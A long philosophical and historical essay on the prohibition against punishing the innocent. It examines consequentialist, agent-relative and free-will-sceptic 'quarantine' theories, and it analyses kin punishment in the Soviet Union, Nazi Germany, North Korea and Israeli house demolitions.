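A consequentialist could also count injustice as one of the bad results to avoid. Robert Nozick, the American political philosopher, considered this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and called it a "utilitarianism of rights". The state would aim to minimise violations of rights, giving more weight to serious ones. Nozick rejected the view and pointed out that it could justify punishing an innocent person to calm a mob. If the magistrate hangs the man, he violates one person's right to life, but if he refuses, the crowd violates the rights of five.

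Giving injustice more weight does not secure the prohibition when every option leads to some injustice, such as when a corrupt police chief will jail five innocent people unless an honest official jails one. The same problem arises with the standard of proof. Altman thinks Smilansky's argument for convicting people on weaker evidence does not apply to a "consequentialism of rights". Byas doubts this because crime violates rights too, so weaker standards that deterred enough robberies would reduce the total number of violations.

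Agent-relative consequentialists, of whom Douglas Portmore is the most prominent, avoid permitting one injustice to prevent several by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. Suppose a corrupt magistrate, Ben, will frame five people unless his colleague Ann frames one. In Ann's ranking, her framing one person is worse than Ben's framing five, while in Ben's ranking the order is reversed. Each ought to bring about the best available outcome in their own ranking, so Ann must not frame anyone, even to stop Ben.

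The rankings may have to depend on time as well as on the person. Suppose Ann knows that unless she frames one man today, she will give in to blackmail next year and frame five. If she ranks all her frame-ups as equally bad, she should frame the man now. To avoid this, she has to rank framing one person today as worse than framing five people later. With enough adjustments of this kind, a consequentialist can reproduce almost any verdict a retributivist gives, including an exception for catastrophes.

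But people usually find consequentialism attractive because it gives everyone the same goal. Ann and Ben no longer share a goal, even if they agree on all the facts and are both perfectly moral. In a 2011 paper, Campbell Brown requires a consequentialist theory to give everyone the same ranking of outcomes, because otherwise nearly every moral theory could count as consequentialist.

Hooker objects instead that a theory does not explain what it assumes. If Ann's ranking puts her own frame-ups near the bottom because framing is wrong, the ranking cannot explain why framing is wrong. Hooker also finds the ranking hard to believe, since one person doing something bad does not seem worse than two other people each doing something equally bad. Agent-relative consequentialists can reply that we already believe something like this about killing, and that every theory has to start somewhere. That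 is fair, but it means that their ban is comparable to the retributive one because they copied it.

### How bad is it for a ban to be contingent?

All these theories face the dilemma set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A ban justified by its effects is contingent, because it would lapse if those effects changed, while a ban that is not contingent seems to need some other justification. The bans defended by Hooker, Hare, and Braithwaite and Pettit are contingent. Hart openly relies on another justification, and agent-relative consequentialists may avoid doing so, but only by changing what "consequentialist" means.

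A ban's dependence on contingent facts isn't obviously a defect. Putting arsenic in a well is wrong because arsenic poisons people. If arsenic were good for people, putting it in a well would be kind. Nobody thinks this makes the ban weak or unreliable, because human bodies are not going to change. A consequentialist can say the same about a ban on framing innocent people, because officials have always been biased in favour of plans that make their work easier, and people have always feared rulers who could condemn whomever they liked.

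Retributivists who accept exceptions for catastrophes also cannot object to a prohibition merely because it depends on contingent facts. In their view, whether officials may jail an innocent woman depends on how many people will die otherwise, which is also a contingent fact.

Some of the facts that support a consequentialist ban are much more stable than others. Human bias is probably permanent. How easily officials can keep a secret depends on the press, the courts and the technology of the time. Who feels threatened by arbitrary power can change within a few years, as it did for German and Japanese Australians when war broke out. A ban that rests on all these facts may protect most citizens very securely but give much less security to an unpopular minority, whose members are also the most likely victims.

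If a law of nature ensured that every frame-up came to light within a year and caused riots that killed more people than the frame-up had saved, utilitarians would have to condemn every frame-up, large or small. Because the law could not change, no study could give them a reason to stop. Their ban would cover the right cases and be perfectly firm.

Framing in the imaginary world would still differ from poisoning a well. Poisoning is wrong because of what the arsenic does to the people who drink it, whereas framing in that world is always wrong because of riots that later harm other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this complaint, that a theory makes rules depend on the wrong facts, from the complaint that it makes them contingent. A utilitarian can answer that the framed man's suffering counts too, but it would count equally if he were guilty. A rule-consequentialist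 can add that the best code gives him a right, which the magistrate violated, but the code would still give him that right mainly because of the riots.

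## Criminal justice without desert

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, thought that innocent people would lose their protection as soon as a society stopped asking what offenders deserve. In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), he attacked the view that the only decent reasons to punish someone are to deter others and to reform him. He believed that nearly everyone in England held this view, and did so because it seemed merciful.

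Lewis argued that we can call a sentence just or unjust only by asking whether the offender deserves it. People judge a deterrent only by whether it deters and a cure only by whether it works, so a state concerned only with deterrence and cure no longer considers whether its sentences are just.

Like Carritt two years earlier, Lewis saw that punishing an innocent man can deter others as long as the public thinks he is guilty. He pointed out that any modern state can easily fake a trial. He added that his opponents could not reply that only wicked rulers would do this, because punishing a man who does not deserve it is wicked only if punishment has to be deserved. Any distaste they felt would be "merely a hang-over from the Retributive theory".

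A state that aims to cure people has no reason to punish a scapegoat, but Lewis thought it would still be dangerous, because it would hold people until experts pronounced them cured, however long that took, and could call any inconvenient belief a disease. He imagined a government that classified Christianity as a neurosis and sent believers to institutions, and nobody could object except on technical grounds.

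Lewis is right about people who care only about deterrence. But he also claims that desert is "the only connecting link between punishment and justice", and justice seems to apply even to confinement that nobody deserves. If a business rival bribes health officials to keep a traveller in quarantine after tests show that he is well, the officials treat him unjustly, even though nobody thinks that sick travellers deserve quarantine.

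### Quarantine for dangerous people

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, both free will sceptics, have modelled a theory of criminal justice on quarantine. As Caruso explains in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, most sceptics think that our actions ultimately result from factors beyond our control, whether earlier causes, chance or luck. They conclude that nobody deserves to suffer just for having done wrong. Caruso imagines an all-knowing judge who decides how to treat people after death, when rewards and punishments can do no further good. Anyone who thinks the judge should still treat a murderer worse than a nurse believes in the kind of desert that sceptics reject.

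Sceptics about desert can still distinguish people who committed a crime from people who did not, but they cannot say that only offenders deserve punishment. In *Justice without Moral Responsibility*, Shaw describes what retributivists fear would happen if the justice system abandoned desert, including the framing of innocent people, grossly excessive punishments and the loss of safeguards for the accused.

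Pereboom's answer begins with people who carry dangerous diseases. They are usually not to blame for being ill, but we think a state may sometimes quarantine them, because people have a right to defend themselves and others. If the sceptics are right, a violent criminal is not to blame for being violent either. He is still dangerous, so the state may detain him for the same reason.

The comparison with disease also limits what the state may do to offenders. States don't quarantine people for a cold, and some minor offenders may likewise need only monitoring. Under the "principle of least infringement", the state must use the least restrictive measure that will keep the public safe. It should try to rehabilitate the people it detains, just as it should treat the patients it quarantines, and it may not make their lives worse than safety requires. In a 2021 reply to critics, *Retributivism,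 free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso recommends a maximum term of about twenty years. The state could extend it only by showing, at regular intervals, that the prisoner was still a serious threat.

Caruso's rule for conflicts between safety and liberty forbids framing an innocent person. It allows a state to restrict a person's liberty only in self-defence or the defence of others, and only in response to the danger that this person poses. The magistrate who faces a murderous crowd may therefore detain members of the crowd, but he may not hang an innocent man to satisfy them, because the man is not the source of the danger. The rule forbids the hanging however many lives it would save, and even if it would stay secret. For the same reason, Caruso rules out threatening an offender's relatives.

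This ban is much firmer than Bentham's, and it rests on a fact about the man himself, that he is harmless. But someone can be innocent without being harmless.

### A man judged 80 per cent likely to kill

Suppose Martin is a sane thirty-year-old who has never broken the law or threatened anyone. A screening test based on brain scans and his life history puts his chance of killing someone within five years at 80 per cent, and nothing milder than detention would stop him. May the state detain him?

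If the test is accurate, 80 of every 100 people like Martin will kill. Detaining all 100 for five years would save at least 80 lives, but it would also confine 20 people who would never have killed anyone. Pereboom and Caruso considered whether their theory would allow detention in a case like this, where serious violence is highly likely and nothing milder would work, and answered, "Perhaps it would."

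Michael Corrado, an American legal scholar who also doubts that anyone deserves punishment, quotes this answer in *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof* (2019). He argues that detaining people like Martin follows from the theory, even though Pereboom and Caruso would prefer to detain only offenders. He adds that milder measures don't remove the problem, since even an ankle bracelet restricts someone who has committed no crime.

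Martin would also find it hard to defend himself. If prosecutors accused him of a murder, he could try to show that he was somewhere else, but he could not use an alibi to rebut a prediction about the next five years. Corrado quotes Ferdinand Schoeman, an early defender of criminal quarantine, who admitted that a person classed as dangerous can do little to get himself reclassified. Corrado also doubts that a state looking for dangerous people would need a fixed list of crimes. He points out that Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union until 1958 and China until 1997 could punish dangerous behaviour that no law prohibited.

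Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, explains that Corrado would let a state detain people who have committed no crime in only two situations. Either a mental disorder prevents them from understanding or obeying the law, or they have clearly shown an intention to harm someone, and neither is true of Martin.

But Lemos thinks that sceptics may have no good reason to stop there. If nobody deserves anything, the choice of system depends on what rational people would prefer, and they might well prefer one that detains people like Martin. Any given person would be unlikely to fail the test. Those who failed would live comfortably, work, see their families often, and leave once the state could no longer show that they were dangerous. Everyone else would be safer. Lemos does not recommend this. He thinks Corrado's worries about liberty are legitimate, and that the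 difficulty of addressing them without appealing to desert is a reason to reconsider whether people have free will, or at least to live as if they do.

### Prediction, liberty and comfort

Caruso replies that nobody can predict violence this well. He thinks that people who have committed no crime should be presumed harmless, just as people accused of crimes are presumed innocent. He takes the idea of a "presumption of harmlessness" from Jean Floud and Warren Young.

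Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million will kill someone in the next five years. A test identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Although the test seems accurate, someone it flags has less than a 1 per cent chance of killing anyone in that time. For that chance to reach 80 per cent, the test could wrongly flag only about 22 people, or roughly one in every 44,000 harmless residents.

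The presumption may also require a probability above 80 per cent. A jury that thought a man was 80 per cent likely to have committed a murder would have to acquit him, and it would be odd to require weaker evidence for a murder that has not happened. But the presumption protects Martin only until there is a test accurate enough to overcome it. Caruso accepts that there could be exceptions. He imagines that somebody has secretly given a man a drug that makes him virtually certain to commit murder within a week. There is no antidote, and the man is too strong for monitoring alone to work. The retributivists with whom Caruso has discussed this case agree that they would lock the man up for the week, although he has done nothing to deserve it. So they too have to explain when a state may detain someone who has committed no crime.

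Caruso distinguishes the drugged man, who is not in control of his actions, from people who can respond to reasons. If we think a sane person is going to hurt someone, we can reason with him or remind him of the law, but we should leave him free to decide. This reply is similar to Smilansky's objection to punishing people in advance, and it would protect Martin even from a very accurate test.

However, it is harder to reconcile with the rest of the theory. A murderer who has served twenty years may also be able to respond to reasons, yet Caruso would let the state keep detaining him if he was still dangerous. If the murderer deserves detention no more than Martin does, his crime seems to matter only as evidence of what he will do next, and the evidence about Martin may be just as strong.

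A sceptic could answer that the murderer, unlike Martin, had a chance to stay free by obeying the law. This is Hart's principle of fair opportunity, and Corrado recommends something similar. He argues that people can control their own lives if a state punishes only after a conviction, under a law that already existed, and for a limited time. Those safeguards do not depend on anyone deserving to suffer. They do require that people can guide their behaviour by the law, but most sceptics think we can do that even without free will.

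Good conditions make Martin's detention less harmful, but he would still lose five years of ordinary life because of what a test predicted. If he does not deserve that loss, the state presumably owes him compensation. Smilansky has argued that anyone who denies free will must say the same of every prisoner. He argues that compensating them would require "funishment", meaning prisons so delightful that people would commit crimes to get in.

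The philosopher Benjamin Vilhauer thinks quarantine has the same problem. In *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation* (2024), he points out that if governments paid people very generously for staying in quarantine, some healthy young people would infect themselves for the money. Officials therefore have to keep quarantine unattractive enough to deter people from doing this, and they need a moral reason to do so. Caruso accepts deterrence only as a by-product of keeping people safe. Vilhauer replies that a warden who could make prison more pleasant, but doesn't so that it will keep deterring people, is using the prisoners.

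According to Vilhauer, Pereboom now accepts a consequentialist argument for some deterrence, provided that the treatment is not too severe. This concession may weaken the protection of innocent people. If the state may use a prisoner's discomfort to deter others, Pereboom needs a further reason why it may use only dangerous people this way.

### What people deserve as persons

Vilhauer tries to provide a stricter ban. In *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, he distinguishes what people deserve because of their actions from what they deserve simply because they are persons. The presumption of innocence is an example of the second. Nobody can do anything so bad that he deserves to lose it at his next trial, so the claim to it cannot depend on past behaviour. Free will scepticism does not undermine such claims.

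To work out what else persons deserve, Vilhauer adapts a thought experiment from Rawls's theory of justice. People choose the principles of their society from an "original position", in which they know general facts about human life but not who they will turn out to be. Suppose they consider letting officials occasionally frame a celebrity, because famous defendants attract publicity. The policy would work only if the public did not know about it. Anyone who chose it would be agreeing to be deceived about the basic principles of her society, and Vilhauer thinks this is as irrational as agreeing to be a slave.

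That argument does not apply to policies that everyone knows about, such as detaining all those who fail Martin's test. For these, people in the original position must compare what each person could lose. They must assume that they are as likely to be a target of the system as a potential victim of crime, and they may not add up small benefits to many people. Vilhauer applies this method to people accused or convicted of crimes, but it can be extended to Martin. If his victim could be anyone in a city of a million, he would lose five years to detention, while each resident's risk of death would fall by less than one in a million. People in the original position would reject detention in that case. But if the test showed that his victim would be his wife, her risk would be 80 per cent. Someone who was equally likely to be either of them would surely accept five comfortable years in detention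 to avoid that risk.

In his 2024 paper, Vilhauer tries a version in which people assume the justice system will certainly target them. He thinks they would still accept convictions based on proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a state that convicted nobody would collapse into violence. In his view, they would not accept a lower standard. Presumably they would not let the state detain them on an 80 per cent prediction either. Vilhauer admits he has not shown this version to be fair to the people the justice system should protect, such as Martin's wife.

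Pereboom objects that people in the original position might agree to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save 100 million. Killing her would use her merely as a means, even though everyone had hypothetically agreed to it. Vilhauer answers that they would reject a principle allowing this, because they would have to imagine being the person killed. He accepts that this will seem bizarre to many people. His ban is therefore stricter than that of retributivists who allow exceptions for catastrophes, even though he thinks we do not know whether anyone deserves punishment.

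Smilansky still doubts that people who deny free will can keep constraints of this kind, and *Free Will Denial and Deontological Constraints* (2019) gives seven reasons. He has also argued that what we deserve as persons usually depends on what we have done. Everyone deserves clean air, for example, but a man who has polluted his own air by carelessly burning rubbish does not deserve compensation. Vilhauer replies that some human rights are different because nobody can forfeit them.

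But a right that nobody can forfeit belongs to murderers too, so it cannot explain why it is worse to punish an innocent person than a guilty one. Suppose again that rioters will release their hostages if a judge executes an innocent man or a murderer who is now too ill to hurt anyone. Caruso would forbid both executions because neither man is a threat, and Vilhauer would forbid both because people in the original position would not accept the death penalty. Unlike retributivists, neither philosopher has an obvious way to say that executing the innocent man would be worse.

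### Punishment, confinement or neither?

If the state detains Martin, it does not punish him, because officials do not accuse or condemn him and would be pleased if he enjoyed his stay. The ban on intentionally punishing the innocent therefore does not cover his detention, just as it does not cover quarantining a patient.

Courts that believe in desert have used the same distinction to permit detention. In the 1987 Salerno case, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let judges jail defendants before trial for being dangerous. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that this was "regulatory, not penal". Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, compared such laws to those of a police state. Corrado concludes that a state that believes in retribution can still use the methods of quarantine, as long as it denies that it is punishing anyone.

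Lewis dismissed such distinctions. He asked of a man whom the state takes from his home and "cures" against his will, "who cares whether this is called punishment or not?" The name makes no difference to how long Martin is away, but the distinction does affect his complaint. He can object that the state took his liberty because of a prediction, but not that it condemned him for something he had not done. If officials used the test as a pretext for locking up Christians or dissidents, they would be punishing them, whatever they called it.

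By contrast, a murderer whom the state detains only because he is dangerous is not innocent of the killing, and his detention may not be punishment. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal punishment cites work by Zachary Hoskins and by Walen arguing that incapacitation is not a genuinely punitive aim.

If the sceptics are right, however, nobody is to blame in the sense that would make punishment deserved, so a sceptic who punishes the murderer punishes a morally innocent person. Vilhauer accepts this. He calls his own system punishment because he thinks a softer word would hide how much it needs justifying, and he says that a "tragic kind of unfairness" remains.

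Corrado proposes to replace punishment with "correction", which consists of short, deliberately harsh prison terms for people convicted of crimes. As Lemos explains, Corrado compares it to boxing, which would not be boxing without the harsh treatment. Corrado would also pay prisoners for their lost freedom, much as a state pays people whose land it takes. He denies that correction is punishment, because he thinks punishment is retribution by definition. This looks like another case of what Hart called the "definitional stop", since the state would still deliberately impose hardship on people who, in Corrado's view, do not deserve it.

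Critics and defenders also disagree about how many innocent people would suffer. Ken Levy, in *Let's Not Do Responsibility Skepticism*, predicts that a legal system based on scepticism would punish more of them. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Bruce Waller thinks that belief in moral responsibility itself leads to the punishment of innocent people. Neither claim is easy to test, since no country has abandoned desert. Under quarantine, though, a woman wrongly convicted of murder might get out sooner if, as Lemos thinks, experts would often find such prisoners safe to release.

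### Can consequentialists use this ban?

Many consequentialists reject desert, so a ban that doesn't depend on desert should appeal to them. Pereboom has suggested a form of consequentialism that counts respect for fundamental rights among the good results. Vilhauer objects that this view might sometimes recommend framing people, much as Nozick objected to a "utilitarianism of rights". In Vilhauer's example, officials frame a few judges for violating proper procedures, which frightens everyone else in the legal system into following those procedures.

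Vilhauer notes that the comparison with quarantine lets Pereboom limit what the state may do. The judges pose no threat that would justify detaining them, so the right of self-defence does not extend to them. But that limit holds even when breaking it would lead to fewer violations of rights, so it is a constraint, not a goal. If a consequentialist adopted it only as a useful rule, the ban would be contingent, like Hooker's or Hare's.

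A consequentialist could also accept the ban for its own sake, as Hart accepted fairness, and so hold a mixed theory. This would not require believing that murderers deserve to suffer, a claim that often puts consequentialists off retributivism.

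## Punishing the families of offenders

Framing an innocent person deters others only while they believe that person is guilty. Punishing an offender's family requires no deception. It frightens anyone who cares about their relatives, and it works best when everyone knows that the relatives will be punished. Rawls's worries about deceiving the public therefore do not apply, although his worries about unchecked officials do. Hobbes would have allowed a state to take vengeance on a rebel's descendants, and several modern governments have punished people for being related to an offender.

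### Bentham's four kinds of misplaced punishment

In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham calls a punishment "mis-seated" when it falls on somebody who had no part in the offence. He distinguishes four kinds. In vicarious punishment, the offender escapes and another person suffers in his place. Transitive punishment passes from the offender to someone connected with him, such as his child, so that both suffer. In collective punishment, the authorities punish a large body of people because the offender is probably among them. Random punishment falls on a stranger, such as a man who buys land from a secret criminal and then loses both the land and his money. (Drawing lots among guilty soldiers to decide which of them to punish does not count. Bentham calls that "random pardon".)

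Punishing an offender's relatives is usually either vicarious, when the state cannot punish the offender, or transitive, when it can punish him too. Bentham found only one clear case of vicarious punishment in English law, the forfeiture of a suicide's property, which could leave his widow and children with nothing to live on. He compared it to the "sympathetic powder" of Sir Kenelm Digby, a seventeenth-century courtier who claimed to heal wounds by treating some of the patient's spilled blood, even if the patient was on the other side of the world.

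Bentham argued that forfeiture of a suicide's property could not deter suicide, because a man who kills himself has shown that he cares more about his own pain than about his family's. This argument is weak because it considers only the men who killed themselves. Others may have stayed alive for their families' sake, and nobody would have counted them. His better argument is that jurors who pitied the family swore that the dead man had been insane, which saved the property. In practice, Bentham says, they found only the very poorest suicides sane, so the law encouraged perjury and punished the families least able to bear it.

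Bentham gives five reasons why punishing relatives usually fails. Many offenders have no wife or children, or nothing to forfeit. Some do not care what happens to their families. The suffering spreads through a family without limit, so inflicting one unit of pain on the offender may inflict ten or a hundred units on other people. Because this suffering happens out of sight, it frightens nobody. The public is satisfied once the offender has suffered, so it pities his family and loses respect for the law.

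All these reasons concern results, and a determined government can overcome some of them. It can jail relatives who have no property to lose, count cousins as family if the offender has no children, and publicise what it does. Bentham himself made an exception for rebellion, where he thought officials could presume a "complicity of affection" between the rebels and the people around them. The exception is unfortunate because governments have punished relatives mostly for treason and similar crimes.

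Bentham would allow collective punishment on two conditions. The state must be unable to punish the guilty without the innocent, and the suffering of both together must not outweigh the benefit. He admitted that the second condition "must be left to vague conjecture." In 1736 a mob in Edinburgh seized the city gates and killed Captain Porteous, a condemned prisoner who had won a reprieve. Parliament fined the city as well as punishing its chief magistrate. Bentham doubted that the fine would have much effect, but thought it expressed the nation's abhorrence, and he again presumed that the inhabitants had sympathised with the culprits. He was stricter about New Shoreham, where most of the electors had been selling the borough's seats in Parliament. A new law took the vote from the guilty electors by name, but it also gave the vote to many landowners in the surrounding district, so the innocent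 electors' votes counted for less. As a punishment of the innocent, he thought, this was unjustified, because the legislature had already told them apart from the guilty. (As a reform of elections, he could not praise it highly enough.)

Bentham also accepted reprisals in war, in which an army confines or even kills innocent subjects of an enemy who has broken the rules. He denied that this was strictly vicarious punishment, because it puts pressure on the enemy's sovereign, who may pity his subjects or fear losing their loyalty. But a state that jails a deserter's mother puts pressure on deserters in the same way.

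### Wives and children of "traitors" in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union first made relatives of "traitors of the Motherland" criminally liable in June 1934. The historian Ilic explains in *The Forgotten Five Per Cent* (2006) that the law applied to the families of soldiers who had fled abroad. Relatives who stayed behind could spend five to ten years in a labour camp or five years in Siberian exile. The punishment was vicarious in Bentham's terms, because the state could not reach the soldier.

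Stalin appeared to reject this approach in December 1935, when he said that "the son is not responsible for the father." But on 15 August 1937, during the Great Terror, the security police (NKVD) issued Order 00486, on the wives of men whom military courts had convicted of treason. This time the state had the husbands too, so the punishment was transitive. The police were to arrest wives, including common-law wives, and send them to labour camps for five to eight years. A divorced wife was liable if she had taken part in her former husband's activities, helped him hide or failed to report him. The police were to leave pregnant, nursing, elderly and seriously ill women at home temporarily, under observation. They had to arrest a sick wife as soon as she recovered, and Ilic says that similar rules applied to nursing mothers and elderly women.

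The order spared wives who had denounced their husbands, which suggests that the state blamed the other wives for keeping silent. But many of the husbands had committed no treason, so their wives had nothing to report. These women could have escaped punishment only by falsely accusing their husbands before someone else did.

Children over fifteen could be punished if officials thought them "socially dangerous", and younger ones went to NKVD homes unless someone else took them in. The University of Gloucestershire's *Arrest of Wives* (2017) reports that fear kept many people from offering to take them in, while some nannies looked after the children for years without pay.

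Within months, officials had extended the order to the families of people arrested in campaigns against Poles, Romanians and other national groups. The camps and orphanages could not hold them all, so in November 1937 the NKVD told its officers to exile these wives instead. A report from Kiev dated 1 December listed 12,349 wives and 18,951 children already resettled. By October 1938 the police had arrested more than 18,000 wives under Order 00486. The NKVD then limited arrests to women who had helped their husbands or whose own opinions made them suspect.

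The official grounds were that these women were "socially harmful" and that treason ran through families. Alexopoulos (2023), in *The Collective Punishment of Kin under Stalin*, reports that Bolsheviks thought strong family ties competed with loyalty to the state. In November 1937 Stalin promised to eliminate each enemy's "entire lineage". In old age, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, defended the arrests by saying that they had stopped the families from spreading complaints. On that reasoning, the state could arrest a wife without any evidence against her, because her husband's arrest gave her a reason to complain.

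The practice continued after the Terror. According to Alexopoulos, a decree during the Second World War made adult relatives of condemned spies, traitors and collaborators liable to arrest and exile. It covered parents, spouses, children and siblings who had lived with the traitor or depended on him.

Some arrests do not fit any of Bentham's four kinds. The police arrested the wife of Mikhail Kalinin, the Soviet head of state, in October 1938 and held her until shortly before his death in 1946, while he stayed in office. Stalin's personal secretary kept his job for years after his own wife was executed. Ilic quotes the historian Roy Medvedev, who saw "careful calculation" in such cases. The husbands had not been convicted of anything, so these arrests look more like hostage-taking than punishment for another person's crime.

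### Sippenhaft in Nazi Germany

Five days after army officers tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told a gathering of officers that a traitor's family would suffer too. He called this *Sippenhaft*, or kin liability, and presented it as an ancient Germanic custom. When a man commits treason, he said, "the blood is bad, there is traitor blood in it". According to the Buchenwald Memorial, the practice was illegal even under the Third Reich, and officials ignored whether relatives had known about the plot.

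According to Loeffel's *Sippenhaft, Terror and Fear in Nazi Germany* (2007), the police arrested about 180 relatives of the plotters, including grandparents, parents-in-law and babies a few weeks old. They held up to 44 children in a special camp at Bad Sachsa and gave them new names. Yet they left some leading conspirators' families alone, and by late October had released many of the wives and more than half the children.

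By then the police had also arrested nearly fifty relatives of German officers who were making anti-Nazi propaganda as prisoners of the Soviets. They had sent two children, aged seven and two, to Bad Sachsa because their father had deserted from the police. One of the captured officers was a military pastor named Schröder. Buchenwald Memorial's *Kin Liability* quotes a prisoner who met Schröder's wife in the camp in March 1945 with their children, aged ten, seven and four.

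The army made much broader threats. Under an order of 2 August 1944, any soldier who served the enemy forfeited his family's lives as well as his own. General Köckling, whose corps was defending Aachen, complained in September that shooting deserters did not deter enough soldiers, and asked for deserters' relatives to be sent to concentration camps. In November the High Command ordered kin liability for desertion, but Himmler had to approve every case. Officials seldom punished the families of ordinary soldiers from Germany proper, though they punished the families of men from annexed regions more often. In one sample of 3,001 military court cases, only 35 may have involved kin liability.

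Loeffel thinks the regime held back partly because arresting German wives and children was unpopular, even among its own leaders. The finance minister and the widow of Admiral von Tirpitz were among those who wrote asking for relatives to be released. Even so, rumours kept people afraid that their families would be punished. Colonel Wilck, who surrendered Aachen, told his American interrogators he knew that Field Marshal von Witzleben's family had been executed, but Loeffel found no evidence that they had even been arrested.

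Lower-ranking officials also took up the idea of punishing families. Fritz Wächtler, a regional party leader, wrote to Berlin several times about the 85-year-old great-uncle of the bomber, Claus von Stauffenberg. Wächtler had no evidence against the old man, but suggested that it was "not impossible" that he "was not indifferent to the whole incident". The police put him in solitary confinement, where he died. Two others humiliated families without orders to do so. A general in Dresden had the body of a conspirator's son, killed in action three years earlier, dug up from the military cemetery. A youth leader stripped a ten-year-old of his insignia in front of his group because the boy's father had joined the captured officers.

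### Three generations in North Korea

North Korea's political prison camps date from the late 1950s. A UN Human Rights Council commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that the state had often imprisoned whole families under a principle called *yeon-jwa-je*, or guilt by association. The offender's parents, spouse, siblings and children could all be imprisoned, whatever their age. The police usually spared a married daughter, because they considered her part of her husband's family, and sometimes spared a spouse who accepted an immediate divorce.

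The commission traced the justification for punishing relatives to an instruction by North Korea's founder, Kim Il-sung, that the "seed" of class enemies "must be eliminated through three generations." Camp guards learned the instruction in basic training, and some camps displayed it on large boards. North Korean diplomats have denied that political prison camps exist, so they have not defended the principle to the UN.

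Kim Hye-sook was thirteen when security agents arrested her on her way home from school. She spent 28 years in a camp without learning why, so if her imprisonment was meant to condemn her, she did not know what for. After her release, a relative told her that her grandfather had fled to South Korea during the Korean War. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention (2013) noted that the authorities often do not tell detainees why they are being held.

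At first North Korea's camps held purged officials, landowners and people who had collaborated with Japan, along with their families. Later the state punished families for much smaller offences. In 2005 it sent a professor and almost all his family to a camp because he had told colleagues that the leader, Kim Jong-il, was born in Russia. An official killed himself after blaming the country's leadership for food shortages, and the police then took away his wife and three of his children. The English law that Bentham attacked also punished the family of a person who killed himself, but it did so because of the suicide, while North Korea punished this family because of the official's remark.

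A South Korean research group identified why 832 inmates of North Korean camps were held, and classed 35.7 per cent as held only because of someone else's offence. The figure comes from interviews with people who left the country, so it may not represent all prisoners. In 2014 the commission saw some signs that the state was sending fewer relatives to the camps, though it still did so in prominent cases. *High Commissioner's Report on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), says that satellite images and other monitoring confirm that at least four camps are still operating.

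### Laws against it

Rules against punishing relatives are very old. Deuteronomy 24:16 forbids putting parents to death for their children's crimes or children for their parents', and says that "every man shall be put to death for his own sin". In the Second Book of Kings, King Amaziah executes the men who murdered his father but spares their children because of this law. The rule limits human judges, since elsewhere the Bible describes God as punishing children to the third and fourth generation, a phrase Hobbes borrowed for rebels. The rule also mentions only execution, so it leaves open whether a king might exile or fine a murderer's son.

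The US Constitution bans a subtler penalty from English law, under which a traitor's blood became "corrupted" and nobody could inherit through him. An innocent man could lose his innocent grandfather's estate because his claim passed through a guilty father. Bentham thought lawyers had invented this cruel fiction to disguise the injustice of confiscation. Article III provides that a conviction for treason shall not "work Corruption of Blood, or Forfeiture except during the Life of the Person attainted". Congress may therefore take a traitor's farm while he lives, and his family may have to leave it, but his heirs get it back when he dies.

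Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is much broader. It forbids punishing a protected person for an offence that he or she "has not personally committed", as well as collective penalties, reprisals and "all measures of intimidation". A government cannot comply by renaming a punishment that still intimidates people, nor can it subject protected civilians to the reprisals that Bentham allowed. But the convention mainly protects civilians in the hands of a foreign power during war or occupation, so even if it had existed then, it would not have helped a Soviet wife arrested by her own government or the plotters' families in Germany.

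### House demolitions, deportation and schooling

Since 1967 the Israeli army has demolished or sealed the homes of many Palestinians who carried out attacks or whom it suspected of doing so, including homes where only their relatives still lived. In 2020 a UN Special Rapporteur put the total at about 2,000. The army acts under Regulation 119, an emergency rule dating from the British Mandate in Palestine. The army stopped the practice in 2005, amid criticism and doubts about whether it worked, and resumed it in 2014.

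Israeli governments defend demolition as a deterrent. They argue that prison cannot frighten an attacker who expects to die, but that he may still care whether his parents have a home. Bentham took the opposite view about suicides. Israel's Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld the policy. It has held that the regulation remains valid despite the Geneva Convention because it is part of local law, and that demolition is not collective punishment because its purpose is to deter. Some of the Court's judges disagree, including Justice George Karra, who objected that the policy "inflicts severe harm on innocent people". The Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer called it unjust and inhuman. Critics also point out that the army has never demolished the home of a Jewish settler's family after an attack on Palestinians.

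Demolishing an attacker's family home as a deterrent may still violate the prohibition, because deterrence is a common purpose of punishment and the army destroys the house because of the attack. If the attacker's parents were pleased to move, the demolition would lose most of its deterrent effect, so their loss is part of the plan. The same is true of a son's suffering when officials jail him because his parent is a dissident. The prohibition also covers people whom nobody accuses, so defenders cannot rule out a violation by pointing out that the army does not accuse the parents of anything.

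When the army wanted to send relatives of attackers from the West Bank to Gaza in 2002, however, the Court allowed this only for relatives who were dangerous themselves. It said that the army could not move a harmless relative even if doing so would deter other attackers. It is hard to see why deterrence should justify destroying a harmless relative's home but not making him live somewhere else.

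In November 2024 Israel's parliament passed a law that lets the interior minister deport attackers' relatives, including Israeli citizens, to Gaza or elsewhere for seven to twenty years. It applies to relatives who knew of an attack beforehand and did not report it, or who expressed support for it. Supporters say the law will deter attacks and holds relatives responsible for their own conduct. Eran Shamir-Borer of the Israel Democracy Institute, a former army expert on international law, said it could be seen as both discrimination and collective punishment, because it seems to apply only to Arab families.

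Someone who conceals a planned bombing is not innocent, so the ban does not protect her from punishment for concealing it. But a neighbour who knew just as much, or praised the attack in the same words, would not face deportation under this law. A relative is liable for her own conduct only because she is a relative. Parliament could have avoided this objection by applying the same penalty to anyone who concealed an attack and having a court decide who had done so.

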